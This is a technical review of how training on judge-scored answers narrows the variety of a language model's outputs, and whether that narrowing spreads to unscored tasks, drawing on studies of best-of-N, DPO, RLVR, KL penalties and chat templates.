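# Does diversity loss from judged training data spread to tasks the judge never scored?

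## What is judged training data, and what would count as narrowing that spreads?

Judged training data are answers that developers keep, rank or reward according to a judge's score, and that a language model then learns from. The judge may be another language model, a reward model (a network that gives each answer a single number for its quality) or an automatic checker that compares a final result with the known solution. Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text, then train it further on instructions, preferences or rewards until it works as an assistant or a problem solver. Much of this later training uses judged data. The model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a different answer each time.

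Training on judged data tends to make a model's answers to the scored task more alike. This may be no loss for a sum with one right result, but it is a problem for someone who asks for twenty plots and gets one plot in twenty wordings. It is still an open question whether the effect spreads to tasks the judge never scored. For example, if a checker scores only solutions to mathematics problems, the model's stories might also become more uniform.

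### How a judge enters training

The simplest way to produce judged training data starts with best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If the developer only uses this to filter the model's output, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change, so nothing can carry over to another task. Selection can affect other tasks once the developer trains the model on the kept answers, which is called rejection-sampling training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites the chat model Llama 2 as a model trained this way.

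Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Before training begins, the judge marks which answer in each pair is better. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, the judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a typical set-up for summarising Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write summaries that the reward model would score highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces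 the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct.

Developers often use several of these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly published models, describes training its reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training to imitate example answers), then DPO, then RLVR.

### One round of selection in numbers

Suppose a model's openings for a story about a lighthouse fall into four kinds, and the judge happens to rank them from most to least probable. The developer samples four openings, keeps the one the judge ranks highest, and repeats this many times.

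| Kind of opening, best first | Probability in the model | Best-of-4 calculation | Probability among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6⁴ | 0.870 |
| A letter | 0.3 | 0.6⁴ − 0.3⁴ | 0.122 |
| A funeral | 0.2 | 0.3⁴ − 0.1⁴ | 0.008 |
| A joke | 0.1 | 0.1⁴ | 0.0001 |

The letter's chance of winning is the chance that none of the four draws is a storm (0.6⁴) minus the chance that all four are funerals or jokes (0.3⁴). Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-N returns a given answer with probability Aᴺ − Bᴺ, where A is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer and B is the chance that a single draw scores lower.

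The effective number of kinds, 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, measures the narrowing in a single number. It equals 4 when four kinds are equally likely and 1 when only one is left. Here it falls from 3.33 to 1.29. If the model learns the kept answers exactly and the developer runs a second round, the storm's probability reaches 0.9997.

If the developer instead keeps one of the four openings at random, the kept answers still follow the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on average, and the effective number stays at 3.33. Sampling and retraining alone therefore cause no narrowing in this idealised case. If the judge ranks the kinds in reverse, with the joke first, the effective number falls only to 2.96, because the judge's choices make the rare kinds more common and the common kinds rarer. Selection narrows the answers most when the judge prefers what the model already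 tends to write.

DPO and reinforcement learning produce a similar result by a different method. Beirami and colleagues group them, together with fine-tuning on best-of-N answers, under one objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the starting one. In the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). If the four openings have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the storm's probability rises to 0.74 and the effective number falls to 1.70. If β is 0.5, they are 0.90 and 1.22.

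By contrast, when a checker gives every correct solution the same mark, the formula keeps those solutions in their original proportions to one another. The ideal result removes wrong answers and leaves the mix of right ones unchanged. The penalty is what preserves this mix. Without it, a varied mix of correct solutions and a single correct solution repeated endlessly satisfy the objective equally well. The Olmo 3 developers ran their RLVR stage without the penalty.

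### Narrowing without a judge

SFT can narrow a model even when nobody has selected the example answers, because the model imitates its examples, and examples from few sources may already be uniform. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from stage to stage over 15 tasks. The reasoning line, Think, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning at SFT, before any DPO or reinforcement learning. The Instruct line, which learned from a wider range of sources, was 38% below the base model after its own SFT stage. The researchers attributed the larger drop to the uniform answers of the two teacher models that supplied the Think examples.

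Comparing a base model with a finished chat model gives only weak evidence about judges, because some of the difference in diversity may have nothing to do with scoring. A fair comparison is between the model after a judged training stage and the same model just before that stage, or an otherwise identical model trained on an equal number of unselected answers.

The line between judged and unjudged SFT is not always clear. One of the two Think teachers was DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning. A student that imitates such a teacher can inherit narrowing caused by a judge that never scored the student's answers.

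### What "more alike" means

Unless stated otherwise, diversity here means per-prompt diversity, which is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. Researchers usually sample K answers to each prompt, compute a diversity score for each set of K, and average the scores over the prompts. Kirk and colleagues used 16 answers for each of 500 prompts, as Karouzos and colleagues did for most of their tasks. To measure diversity across prompts, Kirk and colleagues instead took one answer to each of many prompts and measured how much those answers differed. A model that tells one fixed story about lighthouses and another fixed story about trains has low per-prompt diversity, though its output across prompts can look varied.

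The models being compared have to use the same sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model, without any further training, scored about 11% lower on diversity in meaning under their study's common settings than under the model's recommended settings.

Five measures recur in the literature.

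**Semantic diversity (SBERT).** A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. If every pair among four lighthouse openings has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.1, and it rises to 0.6 if every pair's similarity falls to 0.4.

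**Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)** measures lexical diversity. It counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in the set, then divides by the number expected from drawing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, which corrects for length. Four copies of "An old keeper lit the lamp" score about 0.25, while four six-word sentences with no words in common score about 1.

The **Vendi score** turns the table of pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It is e raised to the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, each divided by K. Two copies each of two wholly unrelated openings score 2. The score resembles the effective number in the worked example but gives rare kinds more weight. If the four openings in that example were treated as wholly unlike one another, their Vendi score would fall from 3.60 to 1.52. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from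 the same similarities as SBERT diversity, so agreement between the two counts as only one piece of evidence.

**NLI diversity** uses a natural language inference classifier, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically independent, and above 1 when they mostly contradict one another. For example, "The keeper drowned that night" and "The keeper lived to be ninety" would score above 1.

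**Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Two models can both be right half the time on a single try but differ in pass@4. If one has a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently on every try, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@4 is 50%. Pass@k depends on both ability and variety, so it measures diversity only indirectly.

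Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that the share of unique answers depends on how many answers are sampled. A model that can give only two distinct answers reaches at most 2 in 4 with four samples and 2 in 16 with sixteen. They therefore also averaged over pairs of answers, as SBERT diversity does. Different measures can disagree about the same answers, so no single measure settles whether a model has narrowed.

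### How far is "elsewhere"?

Narrowing can turn up at three distances from the scored task.

The case closest to the training data is a new prompt for the same task. For example, a model trained on judged summaries of Reddit posts might be asked to summarise Reddit posts that were not in the training set. If its summaries are more alike than they were before training, the model has narrowed on the task the judge scored. This effect is ordinary, since any useful training carries over to new prompts for the same task.

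A new subject within the same kind of task is a step further from what the judge scored. Kirk and colleagues tested their models, trained on Reddit posts, on news articles to see whether they had learned the general skill of summarising. Going from algebra problems to geometry problems is a step of about the same size. Narrowing at this distance is informative but ambiguous, because the model may just be doing the scored task on other material. For example, a judge that rewards short, complete summaries of Reddit posts rewards a way of summarising that suits news articles equally well.

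The most distant case is a different kind of task. For example, a checker scores mathematics, and the model later writes stories, brainstorms or picks a random number. The checker's standard of correctness doesn't apply to stories, so if they still grow more alike, the training has changed something more general than how the model handles the scored task. Only this case fully answers the title question. Some pairs of tasks, such as mathematics and programming, are borderline. Both have answers that a machine can check and both reward careful step-by-step work, so stories are a clearer test than programming.

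### The carry-over ratio

To compare studies with different tasks and measures it helps to have one number. The carry-over ratio, a home-made yardstick and not an established statistic, divides one proportional loss by another:

carry-over ratio = [(U₀ − U₁) / U₀] ÷ [(S₀ − S₁) / S₀]

U is diversity on the unscored task and S is diversity on the scored task. The subscript 0 marks the model just before the judged stage, and 1 marks it just after. Suppose SBERT diversity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 on the scored task and from 0.50 to 0.40 on stories, the unscored task. The losses are 50% and 20%, so the ratio is 20% / 50% = 0.4. A ratio of 0 means no carry-over, and 1 means that both tasks lost the same proportion of their diversity. If the scored task narrowed, a negative ratio means that the unscored task became more diverse.

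The choice of starting point can change the figures a lot. On the XSum summarisation benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.451 for the base model, 0.282 for Instruct after SFT and 0.083 after DPO. They report the loss at DPO as 44% of the base model's diversity. The same loss is 71% of the diversity that remained when DPO began. The ratio uses the second kind of figure.

A major weakness of this ratio is that it can take almost any value when the scored task has hardly narrowed, because the denominator is then close to zero. The same researchers tested RL-Zero-Math, an Olmo 3 variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its SBERT diversity fell from 0.146 to 0.144 on algebra problems, a loss of 1.4%, and from 0.279 to 0.201 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, a loss of 28%. The ratio is therefore about 20, but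 the algebra figures have only three decimals, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 14 to 41. If GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replaces algebra as the scored task, the loss is 10.5% and the ratio drops to 2.7. The ratio is worth quoting only when the loss on the scored task is clearly larger than measurement noise, and even then both losses should be reported with it.

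### What "never scored" requires

A task counts as unscored only if no prompt of its kind appears in any stage where a judge scores, ranks or filters answers. These stages include collecting preference pairs, reinforcement learning, and filtering SFT data to keep only high-scoring examples.

Ordinary chat training rarely meets this condition, because its prompts come from people who ask for all sorts of things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, sorts user requests into ten uses, including generation and brainstorming. Chat training data therefore included creative requests early on. The Olmo 3 developers also aimed their SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning data at general conversation as well as mathematics and code. So if a chat model tells similar stories each time, a judge may well have scored its stories.

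A search for shared text can help show whether the training data included a test task. Karouzos and colleagues searched for thirteen-token sequences shared by their test prompts and the SFT and DPO data of the Think and Instruct lines. WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, had 0.0% overlap with all four datasets. WildBench, a set of requests from real users, had 26.4% overlap with the Instruct SFT data and 6.9% with the Instruct DPO data. Because the search finds only copied wording, it cannot rule out that the preference data held other story prompts in different words. It also did not cover the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

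Even the base model may have been influenced by a chat-trained model. To train Olmo 3 on long texts, the developers had OLMo 2 Instruct, an earlier model in the family, write exercises into scientific papers, some of them as debates or film scenes. Documents with these inserts made up about 16% of the 50-billion-token mix for the 7-billion-parameter model. A before-and-after comparison is still valid because both models share this training, but the base model's diversity is a baseline for measurement, not a natural level of variety.

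Models like RL-Zero-Math come much closer to a clean test. They skip SFT and DPO, and their one judged stage rewards a single domain, so a judge had far fewer chances to score a story.

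## Why would choosing answers to one task change the answers to another?

If a model worked like a lookup table, with a separate set of numbers for every prompt, training it on an algebra problem would change the numbers for that problem but not the numbers for "write a story about a lighthouse." Its stories would stay as varied as before, however strictly a judge selected the algebra answers.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) describes the null case for reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a model learns each question independently. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives every answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.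 If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward is 0, no answer differs from the average, and the question produces no update. In the null case, the answers to a question the model had never solved would therefore stay as they were in the base model. In the paper's experiments those answers became less varied, so the model did not learn each question independently. A story prompt is further removed from the training than an unsolved question, because training on mathematics never samples an answer to it.

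A language model computes every answer with the same weights. An update that makes one algebra solution more likely changes weights that also help produce stories. Training on one task can therefore change the answers to another, but sharing weights doesn't determine how large the change is, or even whether it reduces variety.

### Two prompts with one shared number

Choosing answers to one task can change the answers to another even in a model with only three adjustable numbers, a, b and s. The model answers prompt A, which a judge scores, and prompt B, which no judge scores. Each prompt has a "plain" answer and an "odd" one. The log-odds of the plain answer (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the odd answer's) are a + s on prompt A and b + s on prompt B, so the prompts share only s. All three numbers start at 0, which makes the two answers to each prompt equally likely.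 Entropy measures the variety of answers, from 0 bits when the answer is always the same to 1 bit for an even split.

The judge prefers the plain answer, and training raises A's log-odds by 2. Ordinary gradient training changes a and s equally because each adds one for one to A's log-odds, so each rises by 1. Training doesn't change b, but B's log-odds also rise by 1 because A and B share s.

| Prompt | Log-odds of plain | Probability of plain | Entropy (bits) |
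|---|---|---|---|
| A and B before training | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A after training | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| B after training | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| B before training, if b = −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| B after training, if b = −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With b at 0, A loses 47% of its entropy and B loses 16%, so the carry-over ratio is about 0.34. The ratio depends on both how much the prompts share and how long training runs. If training raises A's log-odds by 6 instead of 2, still split equally, A's entropy falls to 0.02 and B's to 0.28, and the ratio becomes 0.74.

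The last two rows of the table start B at b = −1, where the model prefers the odd answer. The same shift in s cancels that preference, and B's entropy rises from 0.84 to 1 bit. Sharing can therefore make the answers to an unscored task more diverse as well as less diverse. If s rose by 2, B would go from −1 to +1. Its entropy would be 0.84 bits before and after, although the model would have switched from mostly odd answers to mostly plain ones.

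### What the shared part might be

A real model has no single number s to inspect, so researchers can only propose what the shared part does and work out what each proposal predicts. Four proposals are plausible, and several may apply to the same model.

The simplest explanation is a general sharpening of next-token probabilities. Training on judged answers often strengthens tokens that were already likely, and the model may become more confident everywhere, as if someone had lowered the sampling temperature for every prompt. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four lighthouse openings from the earlier example (probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) were each chosen in a single draw, halving the temperature would cut the effective number of kinds from 3.33 to 2.54, even though no judge had scored a story.

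Sharpening multiplies log-odds, whereas a change in s adds to them. If B's log-odds start at −1, doubling them to −2 lowers its entropy from 0.84 to 0.53 bits, while the shared shift towards plain answers raised it to 1 bit. If sharpening is the cause, every open-ended task should narrow towards whatever the model already favoured there, the ranking of possible next tokens should barely change, and a higher sampling temperature should restore the lost variety.

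Another possible cause is a learned style or format. If the judge scores orderly answers higher, meaning ones that restate the request, proceed in steps and end with a clear result, the model may learn to write everything that way. Stories would then become more alike in the features the judge rewarded, such as openings, layout and tone, but perhaps much less so in plot. The effect would vary by task, and a task whose answers used to lean the other way could become more varied, like B when it started at −1. Explicitly asking for a different style should also recover much of the variety, because the model's default has changed but it may still be able to write in other ways.

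Forgetting is a third possibility. Training that improves a model's mathematics may overwrite behaviour that mathematics never uses, such as an unusual narrative voice. If so, the rarest kinds of answer should disappear first, and ability should decline along with variety. Raising the temperature would not help much, because it makes unlikely tokens more likely without restoring the skill of combining them into a good story. Mixing old material into the training should prevent the loss. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that when RLVR lowers pass@k, models often lose earlier skills as well. That fits forgetting, but a common cause could also produce both losses without one leading to the other.

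### The chat template as a trigger

The fourth candidate is the chat template, the fixed frame of markers that tells a chat model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. The same frame surrounds every training example, whatever the request, so it could become a cue for the habits the model learned in training. If so, a model that gives uniform answers inside the frame should give varied ones when the frame is removed, even though its weights haven't changed.

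Yun, An and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Price of Format*, using five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks. They gave each model the same requests both inside its full template and as bare instructions, with the same sampling settings. For the story and common-sense tasks, they sampled 10 answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. For open-ended requests, such as a random news item or a travel recommendation, they sampled 1,024 answers and measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles.

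The bare instruction gave more varied answers than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons, including all 15 on stories. On WritingPrompts, the template reduced diversity by 15% to 27%, depending on the model. On ROCStory, another set of stories to complete, the reduction was 29% to 55%.

The researchers then removed the template piece by piece. When they replaced the markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, diversity recovered only slightly. With plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, it recovered somewhat more but stayed well below its level with the bare instruction. Raising the temperature also increased diversity much less inside the template than outside it. Adding a request for creativity inside the template raised a small Llama model's diversity on WritingPrompts only from 0.329 to 0.343, compared with 0.477 for the bare instruction.

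These results fit the trigger account, but a retraining experiment in the same study complicates it. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same instruction data twice, once with the chat template and once without any chat formatting.

| Training format | Test format | WritingPrompts | ROCStory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| Template | Bare instruction | 0.551 | 0.474 |
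| Bare instruction | Bare instruction | 0.526 | 0.398 |

If the markers were the whole cause, the model that never saw them should have been as varied as the template-trained model tested without them. On WritingPrompts it closed 80% of the gap between the first two rows, but on ROCStory only 31%. So most of the narrowing on ROCStory appeared without any template to trigger it. One explanation is that a bare instruction restores variety partly because it looks unlike the model's training examples, so the model reverts to behavior it learned earlier. That would also explain why the template-trained model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24% when the researchers removed the template. Some of the extra variety may come from answers that handle the request badly.

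Yun and colleagues compared prompts on models that were already trained, so their study cannot show that a judge caused the narrowing. One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had no preference training or reinforcement learning, and the template still made its answers less varied on eight of the nine tasks. If the template acts as a trigger after judged training too, training only on templated maths problems should make stories less varied when users request them through the template, but leave stories requested without it largely unchanged.

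### What a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty described earlier, whose strength is set by β, discourages large moves away from the starting model, so it might seem to protect the diversity of stories too.

The protection depends on which prompts the developer uses to compute the penalty. The objective that Song and colleagues write out averages over only the training questions, so it includes no story prompts. For each question, the penalty compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

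In the two-prompt example, a penalty on A depends only on the sum a + s. Suppose training ends with A's log-odds at 1. If a and s are both 0.5, B's log-odds are 0.5 and its entropy is 0.96 bits. If a is −1 and s is 2, the penalty is the same, but B's log-odds are 2 and its entropy is 0.53 bits. Gradient training that starts with a and s at zero would reach the even split, so here the penalty helps B indirectly by limiting how far A moves. In a large model, nobody knows the split in advance. A developer who wanted to protect diversity in stories directly could also compute the penalty on story prompts.

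GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalty often fails to preserve variety even on the scored prompts. ("Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one kind of answer when several would be good.) They begin with the ideal solution described earlier. For two answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards R₁ and R₂, it implies that:

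log [new(y₁) / new(y₂)] = log [old(y₁) / old(y₂)] + (R₁ − R₂) / β

If β is 0.001, which the researchers describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. Almost all the probability then goes to the answer with the highest reward. This concentration is the best solution to the training objective, so more computing power or a better algorithm would not prevent it.

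If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and correct answers keep their original proportions whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because a correct answer that starts out rarer than the others stays rarer. The failure is milder if we compare the model before and after training, since training preserves the existing imbalance but does not add to it.

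In practice, training can reduce diversity more than the formula predicts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so this collapse suggests either that the ratio was already very uneven or that the runs did not reach the ideal solution.

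Other researchers disagree about the cause. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the reverse KL divergence, the version that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, because it lets a model favour some likely answers and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in effect that this happens when a model is too inflexible to match its target, and that a flexible one can match a target with many good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer that was possible before training keeps a probability above zero. The proof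 is correct, but that probability could be as low as one in 10⁴³, and nobody would ever see such an answer in a sample.

The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues does not by itself apply to prompts left out of training. They state it for one distribution of answers and note that it applies in the same way to the answers to a given prompt. A story prompt outside the training set has no reward and no penalty, so the objective has the same value however the model answers it. An ideal solution for algebra could write varied stories or repeat a single story forever. If a developer did apply the penalty to story prompts and gave every story the same reward, the ideal solution would keep the starting model's distribution of stories. The theory can therefore explain why a judge narrows the scored task, but any spread to other tasks has to come from the shared weights and how training changes them along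 the way.

### How far maths-only training moves a model elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured how much training on one subject changes a model on others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. Two versions used SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its long "thinking" mode on for one version and off for the other. The researchers kept only solutions with a correct final answer. The third version used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. An answer checker therefore judged the training data for all three versions.

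The researchers tested the models on mathematics and on four sets of tasks that need little reasoning. CoQA contains questions from conversations about a passage, MC-TACO tests common sense about time, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and HaluEval tests whether it recognises invented facts. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
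|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Average of the four non-reasoning tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Both kinds of training improved mathematics, but SFT damaged the other abilities and reinforcement learning slightly improved them. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared models released by other developers. They divided each model's relative gain on the non-reasoning tests by its relative gain on mathematics, a calculation similar to the carry-over ratio for diversity. The result was negative for all nine SFT-trained models and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning.

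Next-token probabilities showed the same pattern. On MATH-500, which covers the subject the models were trained on, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the SFT model with thinking off and 0.084 for the reinforcement-learning model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following and was outside that training, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019. The SFT model therefore drifted 76% as much on instructions as on mathematics, while the reinforcement-learning model drifted 23% as much.

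The researchers also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model chose. The average shift was 10.6 places for SFT and 0.98 for reinforcement learning. General sharpening should produce a shift close to zero, but so would training that hardly changed the model. The SFT result looks more like a learned style. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens in the SFT model's output had changed rank, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are typical of a long attempt at a mathematics problem.

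A small change in a model's output probabilities can accompany a sizeable change in its internal activations. On the non-reasoning tests, activations shifted from the base model's by an average of 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after SFT with thinking on, even though the reinforcement-learning model had gained accuracy and the SFT model had lost more than half of its accuracy. The reinforcement-learning model's activations also shifted more on these tests than on mathematics, where the average was 8.5.

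Some of the contrast may come from how the runs were set up rather than from the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times as high, and they trained the model on another model's text, whereas the reinforcement learning runs trained it on answers it had written itself. The revised abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the contrast mainly to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current answers, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If that is right, training a model on its own best answers, as in rejection sampling, should disturb other tasks less than training it on a teacher's solutions, even when the same checker judges both.

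None of these figures measures diversity. For CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval, the researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so each prompt gave only one answer. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether answers became more alike. When B's log-odds went from −1 to +1 in the two-prompt example, the KL divergence was 0.46, but the entropy did not change.

A model can also lose real diversity while diverging only slightly from the old model. Suppose that at every position it stops using the least likely tokens, which together hold 1.9% of the probability, and keeps the rest in proportion. Its divergence from the old model is only 0.019 per token, the same as the figure for reinforcement learning on IFEval. Yet a 300-token story from the old model would contain at least one of the discarded tokens more than 99% of the time.

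## Does narrowing spread between problems of the same general kind?

Researchers have tested how the effects of training carry over from one mathematics problem to another, from logic puzzles to mathematics, and from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, but they often measured something other than per-prompt diversity.

### Questions the model has not solved

Song and colleagues tracked the questions that models kept getting wrong during training and found evidence that a model does not learn each question independently. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on either 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset or 3,840 somewhat harder ones from DAPO. A checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

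Most studies compare a finished model with the one it started from. Song and colleagues instead treated the whole training run as one long session of sampling. Each epoch (one pass through the questions) draws n answers to every question, so t epochs draw n × t. The researchers then drew the same number from the starting model without training it. For example, at 16 answers per epoch, 30 epochs produce 480 answers to each question, which they compared with 480 from the starting model.

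They counted how many questions had received at least one correct answer so far, and how many different final answers each question had received, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The number of different answers stays manageable because final answers to such questions often repeat. Even with many samples, the starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

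At first the training run solved questions faster than the starting model did, but it later fell behind. By the end, it had solved fewer of its own training questions than the starting model did in the same number of tries. It also produced fewer different answers, even on questions it had not yet solved. The researchers call this loss on unsolved questions the "transfer of diversity degradation". They think the model learns to concentrate on a few answers to questions it gets right, then does the same on questions it gets wrong. They plot the gaps as curves but don't give numbers for them.

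Narrowing could keep a question unsolved by making its right answer rarer. Suppose the starting model finds the right answer once in 500 tries. A set of 480 tries then has a 62% chance of including it. If training on other questions makes that answer ten times rarer from the start, the chance falls to 9%. The checker cannot reward an answer that the model never writes, so the reward can't make that answer more common again.

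### Other explanations for the gap

If a model learned each question independently, it would also solve as many questions as the starting model in the same number of tries, apart from chance differences. Both gaps are therefore evidence against independent learning, but they do not show that a loss of variety is the only thing that spread.

It is not strictly true that unsolved questions receive no update, because the KL penalty also applies to them. For an answer that has become ρ times as likely as it was in the starting model, the penalty in these runs is log ρ + 1/ρ − 1. Its slope with respect to log ρ is 1 − 1/ρ, which is zero when ρ is 1, so the penalty has no effect on a question until something else has changed the answers to it. If an answer has become half as likely, the slope is −1, and training can reduce the penalty by making the answer more likely again. The penalty should therefore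 have worked against the narrowing, but only weakly, since its coefficient was 0.001. A stronger penalty might not have helped. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened theirs, which they built into the reward, the diversity of summaries for each post fell.

Shared formatting is a more serious complication. Rewarding correct answers also rewards stating them in a form the checker can read, and the model can use that form on every question. If the count of different answers treated garbled or unfinished endings as separate answers, learning the format would lower the count even if the model tried as many ideas as before. But better formatting should help the model solve more questions, so it cannot easily explain why the model solved fewer in the training run.

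The number of solved questions is also the stronger evidence because every answer to an unsolved question is wrong by definition, so a drop in the variety of those answers might be harmless. The trained model left more questions unsolved than the starting model did. Some of these were presumably easier and may attract fewer different wrong answers, so the gap in variety between the models partly depends on which questions each average includes.

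At most, the narrowing spread within the scored task, because the checker scored every answer to the unsolved questions and marked them all wrong. Those questions also shared a subject and an answer format with the ones the model was learning to solve.

Results on problems kept out of training extend the finding slightly. Song and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and in recent AIME and AMC competitions, and repeated each training run three times. The table shows average scores for ordinary reinforcement learning at the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and at the final one.

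| Model | Training questions | Pass@1, best to final | Pass@32, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 23.1% to 21.5% | 46.5% to 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DAPO | 21.8% to 19.6% | 47.4% to 36.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | MATH | 38.5% to 38.1% | 63.4% to 59.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | DAPO | 40.3% to 39.9% | 62.7% to 58.0% |

The Qwen models ended training with single-try accuracy close to their best, but their pass@32 fell by more than four points because their correct answers were concentrated on fewer problems. The Llama models also lost some accuracy, so their drop in pass@32 is harder to interpret. Measuring from the best checkpoint, chosen after the fact, guarantees some decline, but the Qwen losses are several times the variation between repeated runs. Prolonged training on one set of mathematics problems therefore seems to narrow a model's answers to other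 mathematics problems, as one would expect for problems of the same general kind.

### From logic puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used training and test problems that were less alike. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after its instruction SFT and before any DPO or reinforcement learning, trained it on four kinds of grid-based logic puzzle, and tested it on competition mathematics. The model had learned some mathematics in its earlier training, but the puzzle training contained none.

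The puzzle training had two stages, SFT and then GSPO, and an automatic checker judged the data in both. For SFT, the researchers collected worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, and kept only those that solved the puzzle. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that handles each answer as a whole instead of token by token. In this stage, the checker gave full reward for a solved board and partial reward for a partly correct one.

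To see what changed in the model's reasoning, the researchers cut each answer into short passages and trained a small classifier to sort them into nine kinds of step. Two kinds are exploratory: hypothesising, in which the model tries out a claim, and backtracking, in which it rejects a line of work and returns to an earlier point. The table gives averages over 32 sampled answers to each of the 100 difficult problems in OlymMATH-Hard.

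| Measure on OlymMATH-Hard | Before puzzle training | After SFT | After ordinary RL | After RL with a novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising steps per answer | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracking steps per answer | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest unbroken run of set-up, computing and checking steps | 1.39 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 4.14 |
| Pass@1 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
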